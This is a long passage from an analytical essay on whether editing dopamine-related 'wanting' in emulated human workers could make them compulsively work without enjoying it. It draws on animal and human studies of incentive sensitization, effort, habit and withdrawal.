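The most striking evidence that pull can change immediately comes from experiments with salt. Berridge's group taught rats that one tone meant a squirt of water three times as salty as the sea, a taste rats dislike. A second tone meant sugar, and a third meant nothing. The researchers then used drugs to deplete the rats of sodium overnight, which the rats had never experienced, and played the tones again without letting them taste any salt. Neurons in the ventral pallidum, which had fired strongly only for the sugar tone, now fired at least as strongly for the salt tone. Their response to the other two tones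 did not grow. In related experiments, sodium-depleted rats drank a bitter or sour liquid they had learned to associate with salt, again before tasting any salt while depleted.

These rats had no experience of salt being good, so the change can't have come from relearning. But a shortage of sodium makes rats like salt more as well as want it more, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment therefore shows an immediate change in pull but doesn't separate wanting from liking.

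A second experiment separates them better. Rats heard one tone, then another, and then received sugar. The first tone gave them the most information about what was coming, but they poked their noses into the sugar dish far more during the second. Neurons in the ventral pallidum normally responded most to the first tone. When the rats had amphetamine in their systems, or earlier doses had sensitized them, the response shifted towards the second tone. The shift appeared the first time they heard the tones in the new state, and the response to the sugar did not change. The interpretation assumes that the first tone carries most of the prediction and the second most of the wanting, which the researchers accept could be wrong.

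The full version of the model predicts this shift because κ multiplies only the reward immediately ahead. With a single reward r at the end, the first tone has a pull of γr and the second a pull of κr. At work, a higher κ might similarly make the last step before a payoff much more attractive but the first step of a long project hardly more so. An employer who wanted patient research might get a worker who was very keen to close small tickets.

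Zhang and colleagues distinguish how good someone expects a reward to be, how good it is, and how strongly it drives their choices. In their model, κ changes only the last. They describe a "firewall" between motivation and learning, which is useful to an animal because temporary hunger doesn't overwrite what it knows about food. The same separation could be unpleasant for an edited worker, who might correctly predict that an evening of work would be dull, feel drawn to it anyway, and find it as dull as predicted.

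In the older model, by McClure and colleagues, dopamine both teaches the animal what to expect and pushes it directly towards action. The direct push acts at once, so Zhang and colleagues are a little unfair when they criticise the model for changing the pull of a cue only through relearning. When McClure and colleagues simulated a strong dopamine blocker, their virtual rats immediately ran more slowly down a maze. They argued that a weak dose would gradually erode the learned values, which would explain why real rats on a low dose slowed down only over a second day of testing. Conversely, the model suggests that steady extra dopamine would teach workers to expect more from their tasks than the tasks deliver. As in the κ model, they would want their work more than they liked it, but they would also overestimate how much they were going to like it.

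The salt result favours something like κ, because a general push towards action can't explain why one particular tone went from bad to good. Zhang and colleagues concede that some planning models could also explain the change, by working out that salt had become useful. But they point out that the extra pull vanishes almost as soon as the cue does, whereas a planner would probably keep its goal for longer.

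### A worked illustration

This example uses invented numbers and adds a term for effort, which the published model lacks. Suppose an emulated worker is choosing between an hour of work and an hour of rest. The work is worth 4 to the worker, but the effort subtracts 2, for a net value of 2. Rest is worth 3 and takes no effort. An unedited worker rests and gets a value of 3.

Suppose an edit multiplies the pull of every benefit by κ and leaves the aversion to effort unchanged. The pull of work becomes 4κ − 2 and the pull of rest becomes 3κ, so the worker switches to work once κ exceeds 2.

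| κ | Pull of work | Pull of rest | Choice | Experienced value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Rest | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | Either | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 10 | 9 | Work | 2 |

At a κ of 3, the edit leaves the worker with an hour worth 2 to them instead of 3, although they like work and rest exactly as much as before.

This result depends on the gain κ multiplying benefits but not costs. If κ multiplied both, the pull of work would be 2κ and the pull of rest 3κ, so the worker would rest however high κ was. The result also depends on work being worth more than rest before effort is counted. If the work were worth only 2, no general increase in κ could make the worker choose it. A general edit would therefore mostly affect people who would already do the task if it took less effort.

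An edit aimed only at cues for work would be much more powerful. Rest would keep its pull of 3, so the worker would switch to work once κ passed 1.25, where 4κ − 2 exceeds 3. The edit could also make someone choose work that they value less than rest even before counting the effort. If the work is worth 2 and the effort subtracts 2, the worker switches at a κ of 2.5, and the value of their hour falls from 3 to 0. An employer would have reason to prefer the targeted edit because it leaves the worker no keener on leisure, but it could do the worker far more harm.

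It is uncertain whether anyone could make a targeted edit. Zhang and colleagues think that each appetite has its own κ, which would explain why people addicted to drugs mostly want drugs and people short of salt mostly want salt. They also note that the separation is imperfect, since some people addicted to cocaine become hypersexual and some compulsive gamblers have other addictions. They list how the brain directs its gain towards particular rewards as an unsolved question.

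No brain has a built-in appetite for checking invoices, so an editor would have to create one or link work cues to an existing appetite. An easier method might be to raise κ in general and control what the worker sees. In Berridge's experiments with amphetamine, the rats' extra lever pressing faded when the light paired with sugar went off. An emulation's surroundings are software, so an employer could keep such a cue present all day.

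### What an editor could adjust

κ summarises the state of the brain and is not a part of it, so an editor would have to change something that influences it. The candidates come from experiments with drugs and genes, and using them would require an emulation with a working dopamine system, which today's models lack.

One possible edit would slow reuptake, the process that clears dopamine after its release. The mice in Peciña's runway experiment had slow reuptake from birth, so their brains might have developed differently. Cagniard and colleagues avoided this problem in *Dopamine scales performance in the absence of new learning* (2006) by slowing reuptake only after training. The dopamine neurons' steady background firing increased, but their brief bursts, which many theories treat as the teaching signal, did not change. Their experiment is about as close as animal research has come to a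 motivation edit on a trained worker, but it did not measure liking.

Slower dopamine reuptake does not seem to make animals' behavior inflexible. Yin, Zhuang and Balleine (2006) let high-dopamine mice and ordinary mice eat their fill of one food, and both groups then worked less for it, to a similar degree. Cues for a particular food also made both groups work harder for that food specifically. An edited worker might likewise stop when the result of a task no longer mattered. That would limit the hazard, at least for an edit of this kind and strength.

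Methylphenidate (Ritalin) slows the reuptake of both dopamine and noradrenaline. *Neurochemical drivers of effort*, a review by Periche-Tomas, Husain and colleagues (2026), describes evidence that the drug makes healthy volunteers more willing to take on mentally demanding tasks by giving the benefits more weight relative to the drawbacks. This matches the pattern in the worked example, and it involves the kind of effort an office worker makes. Reducing dopamine in rats made them less willing to exert physical effort but no less willing to exert mental effort, though the reviewers suspect that this difference has more to do with the tasks and brain areas studied than with dopamine itself.

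Methylphenidate also speeds up learning from rewards and weakens what people learn about effort while they do a demanding task, according to *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning* (2025). If an edit had the same effect, the worker would be slower to discover that a job was wearing them out.

An edit could also increase dopamine release. In *Effects of methamphetamine on human effort task performance* (2025), Hahn, Molla and colleagues gave 96 healthy adults 20 milligrams of methamphetamine in one session and a placebo in another. In each round of a computer task, participants could press a key 30 times with an index finger for a dollar, or 100 times with the left little finger for up to $4.21. The screen showed their chance of being paid if they finished. On methamphetamine they chose the harder option more often, mainly when that chance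 was low or medium.

They also liked the drug, and it made them feel euphoric. But people who felt more euphoria did not tend to put in more extra effort. The correlation between the two changes was 0.007, and the correlation between extra effort and liking the drug was −0.031. So in people, too, a single drug can raise drive and pleasure largely independently of each other. The study tested only one dose and did not measure dopamine or whether anyone enjoyed pressing keys more.

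Hahn and colleagues found that effort increased most in participants who had chosen the hard option least often before the study. Shulman expects firms to copy unusually productive people. If the finding carries over to emulations, this kind of edit would raise effort less in those workers than in ordinary ones.

An editor could instead change the receptors that respond to dopamine, but the effects are harder to predict. Drugs that activate one family of them, the D2 receptors, reduce activity in rodents at low doses and increase it at high ones. This is probably because some D2 receptors sit on the dopamine neurons themselves and limit dopamine release, while others sit on the neurons that receive the signal. Sulpiride, which blocks D2 receptors, also has mixed effects in people. Periche-Tomas and colleagues report that it can make people more willing to exert mental effort, probably by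 removing the limit on release. *Dopamine D2-receptor blockade in humans disrupts the effect of effort on learning* (Jarvis, Obawede and colleagues, 2026) found that a high dose, meant to block the receptors on the receiving neurons, made people learn less accurately. Among the 42 participants, effort changed how fast people learned on placebo but not on the drug. In an emulation, an editor could adjust the two groups of receptors separately, which no pill can do, and might then make the emulation more willing to exert effort without impairing its learning.

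Some drugs seem to make effort less of a deterrent without making rewards more attractive. Periche-Tomas and colleagues describe an experiment in which 58 healthy people took either the serotonin antidepressant escitalopram or a placebo for eight weeks. Those on escitalopram were more willing to squeeze a handgrip for money and earned more. According to a model of their choices, this was because effort deterred them less. Taking a related drug for a week similarly made people more willing to think hard. But these effects are not dependable. The related drug made already motivated Parkinson's patients work harder and apathetic ones work less hard, and antidepressants of this type leave some patients with less drive.

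Mental fatigue may also have a chemical signal that an editor could suppress. Long periods of demanding thought increase glutamate, a common signalling chemical, in part of the prefrontal cortex, and people then report more fatigue and choose easier options. Suppressing that signal might keep a worker going without changing the dopamine system.

### Hiding the distance to the reward

One odd way to increase effort is to stop the worker from knowing how far away the reward is. In *DNA targeting of rhinal cortex D2 receptor protein reversibly blocks learning*, Liu, Richmond and colleagues (2004) trained monkeys to release a lever when a spot on a screen turned from red to green. The monkeys had to complete several trials to earn a drink of juice, and a grey bar grew brighter as they neared the last one. They made fewer errors as the juice got closer.

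The researchers then injected a DNA construct into the rhinal cortex, which the monkeys needed to connect the bar with the juice. The construct reduced the number of D2 receptors there. The monkeys could no longer learn what the bar meant, and they made few errors however distant the reward was. In NIH's *Brain’s Reward Circuitry Revealed in Procrastinating Primates* (2004), Richmond called them "extreme workaholics". They recovered after 11 to 19 weeks. Reducing NMDA receptors in the same area had no such effect.

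The monkeys could no longer tell from the bar how much work remained. In the model, this means that V had changed, but κ need not have. The experiment gives little reason to think that the monkeys craved work, as the word "workaholics" suggests, and nobody measured whether they liked the juice any less. They also worked more steadily with less dopamine signalling in this part of the brain, so "more dopamine, more work" is too simple a rule for an editor.

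An employer could still find the result attractive, because a worker who treated every step as if it were the last might be steadier and more careful than one who could see the whole job ahead. But the worker would be harmed by being unable to pace themselves or to decide that a job was too long to be worth starting, a different harm from wanting without liking.

### If dopamine makes effort cheaper

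John Salamone has long argued that dopamine helps animals overcome the cost of effort and does not make rewards more attractive. When rats can either press a lever for food they prefer or eat ordinary chow for free, those with less dopamine switch to the chow. When both foods are free, they still choose the one they prefer. Hahn and colleagues' results in people fit this view. They modelled the value of each option as

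value = R × Pʰ − k × E

where R is the reward, P the chance of getting it and E the effort required. The exponent h measures sensitivity to probability, and k measures sensitivity to effort. Methamphetamine lowered k, mostly in the people who had avoided effort beforehand, and did not change h.

This account is hard to tell apart from the κ model by watching what someone chooses. In the worked example, either applying a κ of 2 to all benefits or halving the weight of effort leaves the worker exactly undecided between work and rest. Beeler, Frazier and Zhuang (2012), in *Putting desire on a budget*, make a similar point about the usual test of motivation, in which each reward takes more lever presses than the last. An animal may keep pressing because it wants the reward more or because it minds the effort less.

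Whether "minding less" makes the worker better off depends on whether effort feels less bad or only counts for less in their decisions. Suppose an edit cuts the weight of effort in those decisions from 2 to 0.5, so that work has a pull of 3.5 and beats rest. If the effort also feels only a quarter as bad, the hour of work is worth 3.5, and the worker is better off than they were resting. If the effort feels as bad as before, the hour is still worth 2, and the hazard remains in a slightly different form, because the worker chooses work when rest would be better for them.

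Hahn and colleagues interpret their result as showing that effort became less aversive, but they estimated k from choices alone, and choices can't show whether the effort felt any less unpleasant. To settle the question, an experiment would have to ask people how the effort felt while they were making it. Until someone does that, Salamone's account gives employers some reason to hope that a harmless edit is possible, but they can't be sure they have found one.

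### If dopamine manages energy

Beeler and colleagues agree with much of Salamone's view but think dopamine mainly matches an animal's activity to the energy available. An animal can explore and exert itself freely when food is plentiful, but when food is scarce it should save energy and stick to what has worked before.

They based this on mice with high dopamine that lived full-time in cages where they earned all their food by pressing levers. In one experiment, one lever delivered a pellet for 20 presses and the other required between 40 and 200. The levers swapped roles every 20 to 40 minutes. Ordinary mice concentrated on whichever lever required fewer presses. Mice with high dopamine divided their effort between the two, and so worked harder for no extra food. They noticed the swaps as quickly as the others and learned at the same rate, but what they learned influenced their behavior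 less.

In *Dopaminergic enhancement of local food-seeking is under global homeostatic control* (2012), the same three researchers made mice press a lever for food, and each pellet in a meal took two more presses than the last. The number reset after a half-hour pause. Mice with high dopamine kept pressing longer and ate bigger meals, but they seemed to eat less often, and their total intake was about the same as that of ordinary mice. They pressed far more for that food because they ate so much of it late in meals, when each pellet took more presses. When the researchers instead made the mice wait longer for each pellet, the two groups behaved alike, which suggests that the extra dopamine changed their response to effort and not to delay.

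Beeler and colleagues conclude that dopamine prolongs the pursuit of a goal once it has begun, without increasing appetite overall. Of the rival accounts, this one casts the most doubt on the hazard. The mice took longer breaks after their bigger meals, and if emulated workers did the same, an edit would make them work intensely and then rest properly.

This protection may not carry over to an emulation. Hunger and fullness limit how much food a mouse seeks, but finishing a report doesn't reduce the need for more reports. An emulation might also have no real energy budget, and an editor could set its internal signals to indicate that it always has plenty. Even the mice with high dopamine worked much harder for the same amount of food, which left them worse off if they found the effort unpleasant.

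The experiments also give employers a reason to hesitate. A worker who spread their effort over easy and laborious methods alike would be busy but inefficient. A firm might keep such an edit if it measured hours or keystrokes, but might well reject it if it measured finished work.

Making the task more pleasant might not be an easy alternative. Beeler and colleagues found that mice preferred calorie-free sweeteners to water but would not keep working for them as they did for sugar. Extra dopamine did not change this, although it made mice work harder for food with calories. The mice seemed to like the sweeteners without wanting them much, and a worker might feel the same way about a pleasant but pointless job.

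### If dopamine sets the pace

Yael Niv and colleagues proposed that the background level of dopamine tracks the average rate of reward an animal has been getting. When rewards are coming quickly, the animal misses more reward by being idle, so it should move faster. *Safety out of control* calls this average an "opportunity cost for sloth". *Tamping Ramping* gives the formal version, in which an animal chooses both what to do and how long to take, aiming for the highest long-run average reward.

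Suppose, as a simplification, that finishing an action in time τ uses a/τ in energy, because working faster is more tiring, and that each unit of time spent means ρ in missed rewards. The total loss, a/τ + ρτ, is lowest when τ is the square root of a/ρ. If a and ρ are both 1, the best time is 1 and the total loss is 2. Now suppose an edit makes the worker's brain behave as if ρ were 4. The worker takes half as long, but if the real ρ is still 1, the total loss rises to 2.5, so the worker is hurrying more than the rewards justify.

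Some evidence from people supports the theory. *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* describes a study by Beierholm and colleagues in which people responded faster when their recent rewards had been higher. L-dopa, which increases dopamine, strengthened this link. *Computational Modeling of Parkinson’s Disease Across Scales* (2026) reports that people with Parkinson's disease move as if they underestimated how much reward they lose by taking longer, even when moving faster would earn them more. *Thorndike's Law 2.0* offers a different interpretation, closer to Beeler and colleagues' view, in which an animal can use energy more freely when its average reward is high.

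On this account, an edit could still increase effort without increasing pleasure, but the worker would not crave any particular task. They would do everything faster, perhaps including their hobbies. The theory doesn't predict whether idleness would feel bad, or whether they would rest less, which depends on whether the brain treats rest as an activity with its own rewards or as time lost. The main remaining hazard would be overexertion, and restoring the original background level of dopamine should return the worker to their old pace.

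## How strong wanting becomes compulsion

An edit that increased wanting would make an emulated worker more likely to choose work over rest at a given moment, but that alone would not make the worker compulsive. Plenty of people work twelve-hour days because they enjoy the work or think it matters, and they stop when a child falls ill or a better job comes up. A compulsive worker might keep the same hours, but would often decide to stop and then start working again anyway. Most of what researchers know about how compulsion develops comes from studies of addiction, and they disagree about whether addiction is a compulsion.

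### Compulsion and choice

Robinson and Berridge think addiction can involve a motivational compulsion, in which a very strong urge distorts the way a person chooses. The person may resist the urge many times and still give in eventually. Robinson and Berridge compare this to starvation. Starving people dream about food and can hardly look away from it, and although they still choose to eat, few of them could keep refusing. Robinson and Berridge accept that addiction is not compulsion in Aristotle's sense, which he compared to being carried off by a wind, with the person contributing nothing. People with addictions choose when to use a drug, and they often hold back when using it would get them into trouble.

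A closer parallel to an edited worker is a rare condition in which people are born without leptin, a hormone that signals fullness. They crave food constantly, even when they are obese and don't need it, and their brains still react strongly to the sight of food just after a meal.

Someone who resists nearly every urge can still give in if the urges keep coming. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a worker who wants the evening off has a 99% chance of resisting each reminder of work, independently of the others. With 100 reminders in an evening, the worker has a 37% chance of getting through it without working. The chance of getting through five such evenings is below 1%. One lapse can start a binge in someone recovering from an addiction, but a worker's lapse might only mean answering a message. Work would therefore become compulsive only if the lapses were frequent or went on for hours.

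Critics such as the psychologist Gene Heyman argue that addiction is ordinary choice. Henden, Melberg and Røgeberg (2013), in *Addiction*, set out the evidence for this view. Most people with addictions quit by their mid-30s, often without help. Money, fear of arrest and the wish to be a good parent all affect how much they use. In experiments, how much alcoholics drink depends on how much alcohol they believe the drink contains, not on how much it contains. People who say they have lost control may also be partly excusing themselves. Pickard, Ahmed and Foddy (2015), in *Alternative Models of Addiction*, report that Heyman later found further support for this view in data on recovery.

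Henden and colleagues think the critics have shown only that the desire can be resisted. In their view, behaviour can be compulsive even so. For example, in therapy, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) who fear contamination from dogs can pat a dog and put off washing their hands for longer and longer. Psychiatrists still call the washing compulsive, because certain situations set it off, the person feels driven to do it, often in spite of themselves, and holding back gets harder with time. On this view, people with addictions can still control themselves, but they need much more effort than other people to choose something else.

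Much of this dispute is about what "compulsion" means, since both sides agree that people with addictions respond to incentives and that many recover. Robinson and Berridge suggest that many of those who quit never had the lasting brain changes that their theory describes. This may well be true, but it means the recovery data can't count against the theory unless researchers can measure those changes without relying on who quits.

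Even if the critics are right that addiction is only ordinary choice, part of the hazard remains. The worker in the earlier example chooses work over a more valuable rest and ends up worse off. In that case, though, such a worker could probably stop when given a good enough reason.

### How sensitization develops

Robinson and Berridge proposed the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction in 1993. On this theory, repeated drug use activates the mesolimbic dopamine system and, in vulnerable people, makes it lastingly more reactive. Because dopamine drives wanting but not liking, the drug becomes more wanted without becoming more enjoyable. The extra wanting attaches mainly to the drug and its cues because they are present when the system is most active.

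Rats that take cocaine in short binges with pauses between them become strongly sensitized and show more addiction-like behaviour than rats with continuous access for six hours or more a day. Nobody has tested whether the same is true of edits to emulations, but if it is, an edit that gave a worker a burst of dopamine after each finished task might be riskier than one that kept dopamine steadily higher.

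Some people and animals are more vulnerable than others. Robinson and Berridge report that 25 to 40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and that genes, sex, hormones and past stress all affect how easily an individual becomes sensitized. *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum* describes an experiment in which only 8 of 35 mice kept taking cocaine when some doses came with an electric shock.

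*Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer experiment that used no drug. Mice could activate their own dopamine neurons with a laser by poking their noses into a hole. After they had learned to do this, the researchers added a mild shock to every third activation. Between 30 and 50% of the mice in each group kept poking despite the shocks. These mice had activated the laser more often during training than the others, but they were no less sensitive to pain and had not worked any harder in an earlier test in which each activation took more pokes than the last.

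The difference seemed to come partly from how the mice responded to threats. When Yang and colleagues suppressed the superior colliculus, a midbrain area that helps animals defend themselves, the share of persistent mice in one group rose from 30% to 80%. So premise 4 of the argument, that strong and lasting wanting becomes a compulsion, is probably too simple. Two workers could want their work equally, but only one might keep working once it began to hurt them.

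This could make the hazard very uneven across an emulated workforce. If a firm ran thousands of copies of one vulnerable person, nearly all of them might become compulsive, while a firm that copied someone else might see no cases. But Yang's mice came from an inbred strain and still divided into two groups, despite being almost genetically identical. Copies of one person would start out far more alike than these mice, though different experiences might still lead some to become compulsive and others not.

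A sensitized dopamine system overreacts to cues, especially in places where the person expects the reward, but it is not overactive all the time. Robinson and Berridge give the example of flight attendants who smoke but typically don't crave a cigarette on a long flight until it is nearly over. A sensitized worker might likewise feel fine on holiday and then find it very hard to stop working once back at a desk. Stress or excitement could make the urge stronger.

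People do not always notice their wanting. In one study Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons delivered nothing and often insisted they pressed them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. A worker could similarly keep returning to a task without feeling a craving for it.

Sensitization can last for months or years after the last dose. Heavy use also produces tolerance, a weaker response to the drug, which can hide sensitization for a few weeks after someone quits. This may be why craving is sometimes stronger after a month without a drug than in the first few days.

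The theory's evidence from people has a weak point. Hogarth (2020), in *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect*, reports that people's reactions to drug cues are not reliably related to how dependent they are. Robinson and Berridge cite a meta-analysis in which a one-unit increase in measures of craving and cue response more than doubled the odds of later drug use or relapse. Both findings could be true, because cue reactions could predict later use without tracking the severity of an addiction, but Hogarth's is still awkward for a theory in which those reactions drive addiction.

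It is also uncertain whether work could sensitize anyone. Robinson and Berridge now think some people become sensitized to gambling, food or sex without taking any drug. They base this on brain scans of compulsive gamblers, binge eaters and people in treatment for compulsive sexual behaviour, which show unusually strong reactions to the relevant cues. But scans of people who already have a problem can't show whether the strong reactions caused it. Robinson and Berridge do not discuss compulsive work.

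### Unpredictable payoffs

Experiments with unpredictable rewards give better evidence that sensitization can happen without a drug. In *Chronic exposure to a gambling-like schedule of reward predictive stimuli*, Singer and colleagues had rats press a lever for sweet saccharin for an hour a day over 55 days. One group earned it after every 20 presses, and the other after an unpredictable number of presses that averaged 20. A small dose of amphetamine then made the second group move about 50% more than the first, although the two groups moved equally after a salt water injection.

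*Unpredictable Drug Access and its Relevance for Substance Use Disorders* reviews related experiments by Mascia and colleagues. Rats whose access to saccharin had been unpredictable later worked harder for amphetamine. They had also released more dopamine in the nucleus accumbens while working for the saccharin, particularly when earning it took many presses.

Uncertainty also makes cues more attractive. In a common experiment, a metal lever slides into a rat's cage just before food arrives. The rat doesn't have to press the lever, but many rats approach and bite it anyway. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (Heck, Quertemont and Anselme, 2026) reports that rats typically do this more when food follows the lever only half the time. Rats that start with very uncertain rewards keep responding more strongly even after the rewards become more predictable. The stronger response to uncertain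 rewards is a problem for the κ model, in which a cue that brings food half as often should have a lower learned value and so a weaker pull.

One explanation for why unpredictable rewards increase effort is that dopamine neurons respond to rewards that are better than expected. An unpredictable reward never becomes fully expected, so the dopamine signal persists. Another is that uncertainty is a mild stress that makes animals try harder. Heck and colleagues favour a combination, in which stress and dopamine raise effort in the short term and sensitization gradually takes over. They also point out that animals almost always choose a guaranteed reward over an uncertain one. So unpredictable payoffs can make an animal work harder in a situation it would rather avoid.

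In many jobs, success is unpredictable. A salesperson doesn't know which call will succeed, and a researcher may run dozens of experiments before one works. If the animal results apply to work, a motivation edit would be more likely to cause compulsion in these jobs than in routine ones like checking invoices. An employer could also make the rewards of routine work less predictable by giving praise or bonuses at random. Heck and colleagues note that phone apps already do something similar with unpredictable notifications and endless scrolling.

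The evidence in people is thinner. In some laboratory tasks, people pay more attention to symbols that predict an uncertain reward than to symbols that predict a certain one, even when doing so makes them perform worse. This suggests that uncertainty affects people in a similar way, but being briefly distracted by a symbol is much milder than being unable to stop working.

### Rats that returned to a shock

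The most striking evidence that wanting can separate from liking comes from *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain* (Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge, 2020). The researchers used a virus to put a light-sensitive protein into neurons in rats' central amygdala, a brain region involved in both fear and reward, so that a laser could activate those neurons. Control rats received a virus without the protein, so the laser had no effect on them.

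In the first experiment, rats could poke their noses into one hole for sucrose or another for an intravenous dose of cocaine. For five of the rats with the protein, the laser came on when they earned sucrose, and for six it came on when they earned cocaine. By the fourth day, these rats chose the reward that came with the laser 87% of the time, while the control rats chose the two rewards about equally often. When only one hole was available, the rats with the protein took about 3 seconds to poke it if it triggered the laser and 97 seconds if it didn't. By choosing which reward came with the laser, the researchers could make a rat pursue sucrose and ignore cocaine, or do the reverse.

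They then gave other rats a metal rod that delivered a shock when touched. The laser came on whenever a rat was within two centimetres of the rod. Control rats touched the rod once or twice, then stayed as far away as they could and often pushed bedding over it. The rats with active lasers kept going back, touching it an average of five times in the first 20-minute session, seven in the second and eight in the third. In the third session they also spent an average of 81 seconds nibbling or chewing it, which often shocked their mouths.

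When Warlow and colleagues hid the rod behind a large block, all five rats they tested climbed over the block and touched the rod. In a different box, rats made over 300% more nose pokes to hear a sound that had accompanied their encounters with the rod than to hear a sound from their home cage.

The rats still flinched at every shock, so the laser had probably not made the shocks pleasant. In an earlier study, the same kind of stimulation did not increase liking reactions to sucrose either. Warlow and colleagues concede that the laser may have dulled the pain slightly in some rats, but they doubt that this explains the attraction. They also think the rats wanted the rod and not the shock, because the rats sniffed the rod closely and sometimes held a paw back before touching it. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that an animal can want something without liking it at all.

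The laser activated one small region, and only while the rat was next to one particular object, so the experiment does not show that a general increase in dopamine would have this effect. Activity did rise in the midbrain area where the mesolimbic dopamine pathway begins, but it also rose in many other places. Studies of people who take dopamine drugs for Parkinson's disease are more useful evidence about broader changes. The laser is more like the targeted edit described earlier. Software could copy its timing by activating part of an emulated worker's brain whenever the worker opened a certain kind of task.

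However, this might not work with a dull task. Rats did not become attracted to a wooden block or to a nearly identical rod without electricity, even when the laser came on near these objects. Warlow and colleagues suggest that the target must already matter to the animal, either because it is pleasant or painful. If so, checking invoices might be as hard to make compelling as the wooden block, unless the worker already had strong feelings about it, such as a fear of making mistakes.

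The same stimulation can also make animals more afraid. When the researchers combined the laser with a tone and a shock that rats could not escape, the rats froze longer at the tone. These shocks were stronger than those from the rod, so it isn't clear whether the strength or the lack of escape made the difference. An editor who stimulated a worker's amygdala during a stressful task might therefore make the worker afraid rather than motivated.

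Of 29 rats, 22 showed little interest in touching a metal spout when doing so only switched on the laser. An edited worker might likewise feel no pleasure from the edit, even while it controlled what they pursued.

### When liking stays high

Wanting and liking can separate without a worker coming to hate a task. Robinson and Berridge's theory requires only that wanting grow out of proportion to liking, and they found little evidence that people with addictions usually enjoy their drugs less. Many people believe the theory predicts a decline in liking, which Robinson and Berridge attribute partly to a figure in their 1993 paper that showed liking going down.

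The best evidence on this comes from King, Vena and colleagues (2021), in *Subjective Responses to Alcohol*. They recruited 190 drinkers in their twenties and early thirties and gave each a strong dose of alcohol in one session and a placebo in another. They invited the drinkers to repeat the test after five and ten years. Each time, the participants rated how much they liked the effect they were feeling and whether they would like more of what they had drunk.

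After ten years, 39 participants had alcohol use disorder. From the start, they had wanted more alcohol and liked it more than the other participants. Over the decade, their wanting rose further compared with the others'. Their liking stayed high and seemed to rise slightly, but the rise was not statistically significant.

This fits the incentive-sensitization theory, although asking people whether they would like another drink can't distinguish wanting from cognitive desire. The sample was also small and fairly healthy, as 20 of the 39 participants had only a mild disorder. Ray, Green and Grodin argue in their editorial *Neurobiological Models of Alcohol Use Disorder in Humans* (2021) that more severe drinkers might still come to drink mainly to escape withdrawal and low mood.

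If edited workers followed the same pattern, they might enjoy their jobs as much as ever but find it increasingly hard to stop working. This would be milder than the hazard the shock rod suggests, but probably harder to notice, because the workers could truthfully say that they liked their work.

### Habit and relief

Compulsion has explanations other than incentive sensitization. According to *Addiction as a brain disease revised*, some theorists use "compulsive" to mean that a person acts out of habit, and others use it to mean that the person acts to escape distress.

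A habit, in this sense, is a learned link between a situation and an action that lets a person act without thinking about the result. Robinson and Berridge retell a story from the psychologist Guthrie. He was telling a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid a smoke when the visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking. According to the habit theory of addiction, drugs strengthen such links until habit controls behaviour. Some versions of the theory add a final stage in which even bad experiences with the drug no longer weaken the link.

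To test for habit, researchers train an animal to work for a reward and then make the reward less valuable, for example by making the animal ill after consuming it. If the animal then keeps working at the same rate when no reward is arriving, its behaviour counts as a habit. Hogarth accepts that four such experiments found habits for drugs but not for food. But animals usually stop showing habits when they can choose between two levers with different rewards, or when they start receiving the devalued reward again. Only 3 of 11 similar tests in human drug users supported the habit theory of addiction, and in those three the users, or the more dependent among them, had also understood the task less well. Ersche (2024), in *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction*, still supports the theory and argues that some recent critics have ignored what addiction has in common with OCD.

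Habit seems a poor explanation for compulsive skilled work. Robinson and Berridge point out that people with addictions often have to find new ways to get money and drugs, which they can't do by following a fixed routine. Similarly, a programmer might open a laptop out of habit, but could hardly fix an unfamiliar bug that way.

According to the withdrawal account, each dose of a drug triggers an unpleasant reaction that counteracts its effects. This reaction grows with repeated use, so people eventually take the drug mainly to stop feeling bad. Robinson and Berridge agree that this happens but doubt that it is the main problem, because many people relapse long after withdrawal has ended. In one study, cocaine users had only modest, fairly brief symptoms after stopping, and no lasting mood disturbance over 28 days.

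Hogarth's version avoids part of this objection because it holds that any bad mood, not only withdrawal, can make the drug seem more valuable. In one experiment, smokers smoked until they wanted no more, then went through a procedure designed to put them in a good or bad mood. Those whose mood got worse chose tobacco more often than before, even though they had just smoked.

If Hogarth is right, a motivation edit might never make a contented emulated worker compulsive, while a lonely or anxious one might work constantly to feel better even without an edit. A firm could then reduce the risk by treating its workers well. If Robinson and Berridge are right, good treatment would help less, because sensitized wanting does not depend on distress, although stress can strengthen it.

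### Switching the edit off

The theories also differ on what would happen if a firm removed the edit but left the worker's memories alone. Nobody has worked out these predictions for emulations, so the ones below are inferences from research on drugs and rats.

| Cause of the compulsion | Soon after the edit ends | Months later |
|---|---|---|
| The edit's direct effect on wanting | The urge drops | No unusual urge |
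| Sensitization | Work cues may still set off strong urges | The urges can return, especially at work or under stress |
| Habit | The worker starts tasks automatically in familiar situations | The habit fades if the results are no longer worthwhile, unless it has become rigid |
| Withdrawal | The worker feels bad and wants to work more | The distress and the urge have gone |

The shock-rod experiment resembles the first case. When Warlow and colleagues left the laser off, every rat that had been drawn to the rod touched it at least once more, but seven of the eight then approached and touched it less than half as often as the day before. The rats also began pushing bedding towards the rod. Their attraction had depended largely on the laser and was not a lasting change. But the experiment lasted only days, so it can't rule out slower changes after months of stimulation.

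A firm that saw an edited worker become miserable after the edit ended might conclude that the worker needed the edit. On the withdrawal account, the firm should instead reduce the edit gradually or wait for the distress to pass. With sensitization, the firm is more likely to make the opposite mistake and send the worker back to the same desk and cues too soon, because the worker might seem well during a few weeks away.

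Restoring the whole emulation from a copy saved before the edit should remove the compulsion, whatever its cause, if the copy recorded the brain's chemical state as well as its connections. No treatment for addiction can do this. But the worker would lose every skill and memory gained since the copy was saved, and would probably become compulsive again if the firm gave them the same edit and the same job.

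Restoring only the affected parts would preserve more, but it might be very difficult. Robinson and Berridge say that sensitization involves many brain structures and chemical signals besides dopamine. The worker would also have learned to want certain tasks while learning to do them, so an editor might struggle to remove the wanting without damaging the skill.

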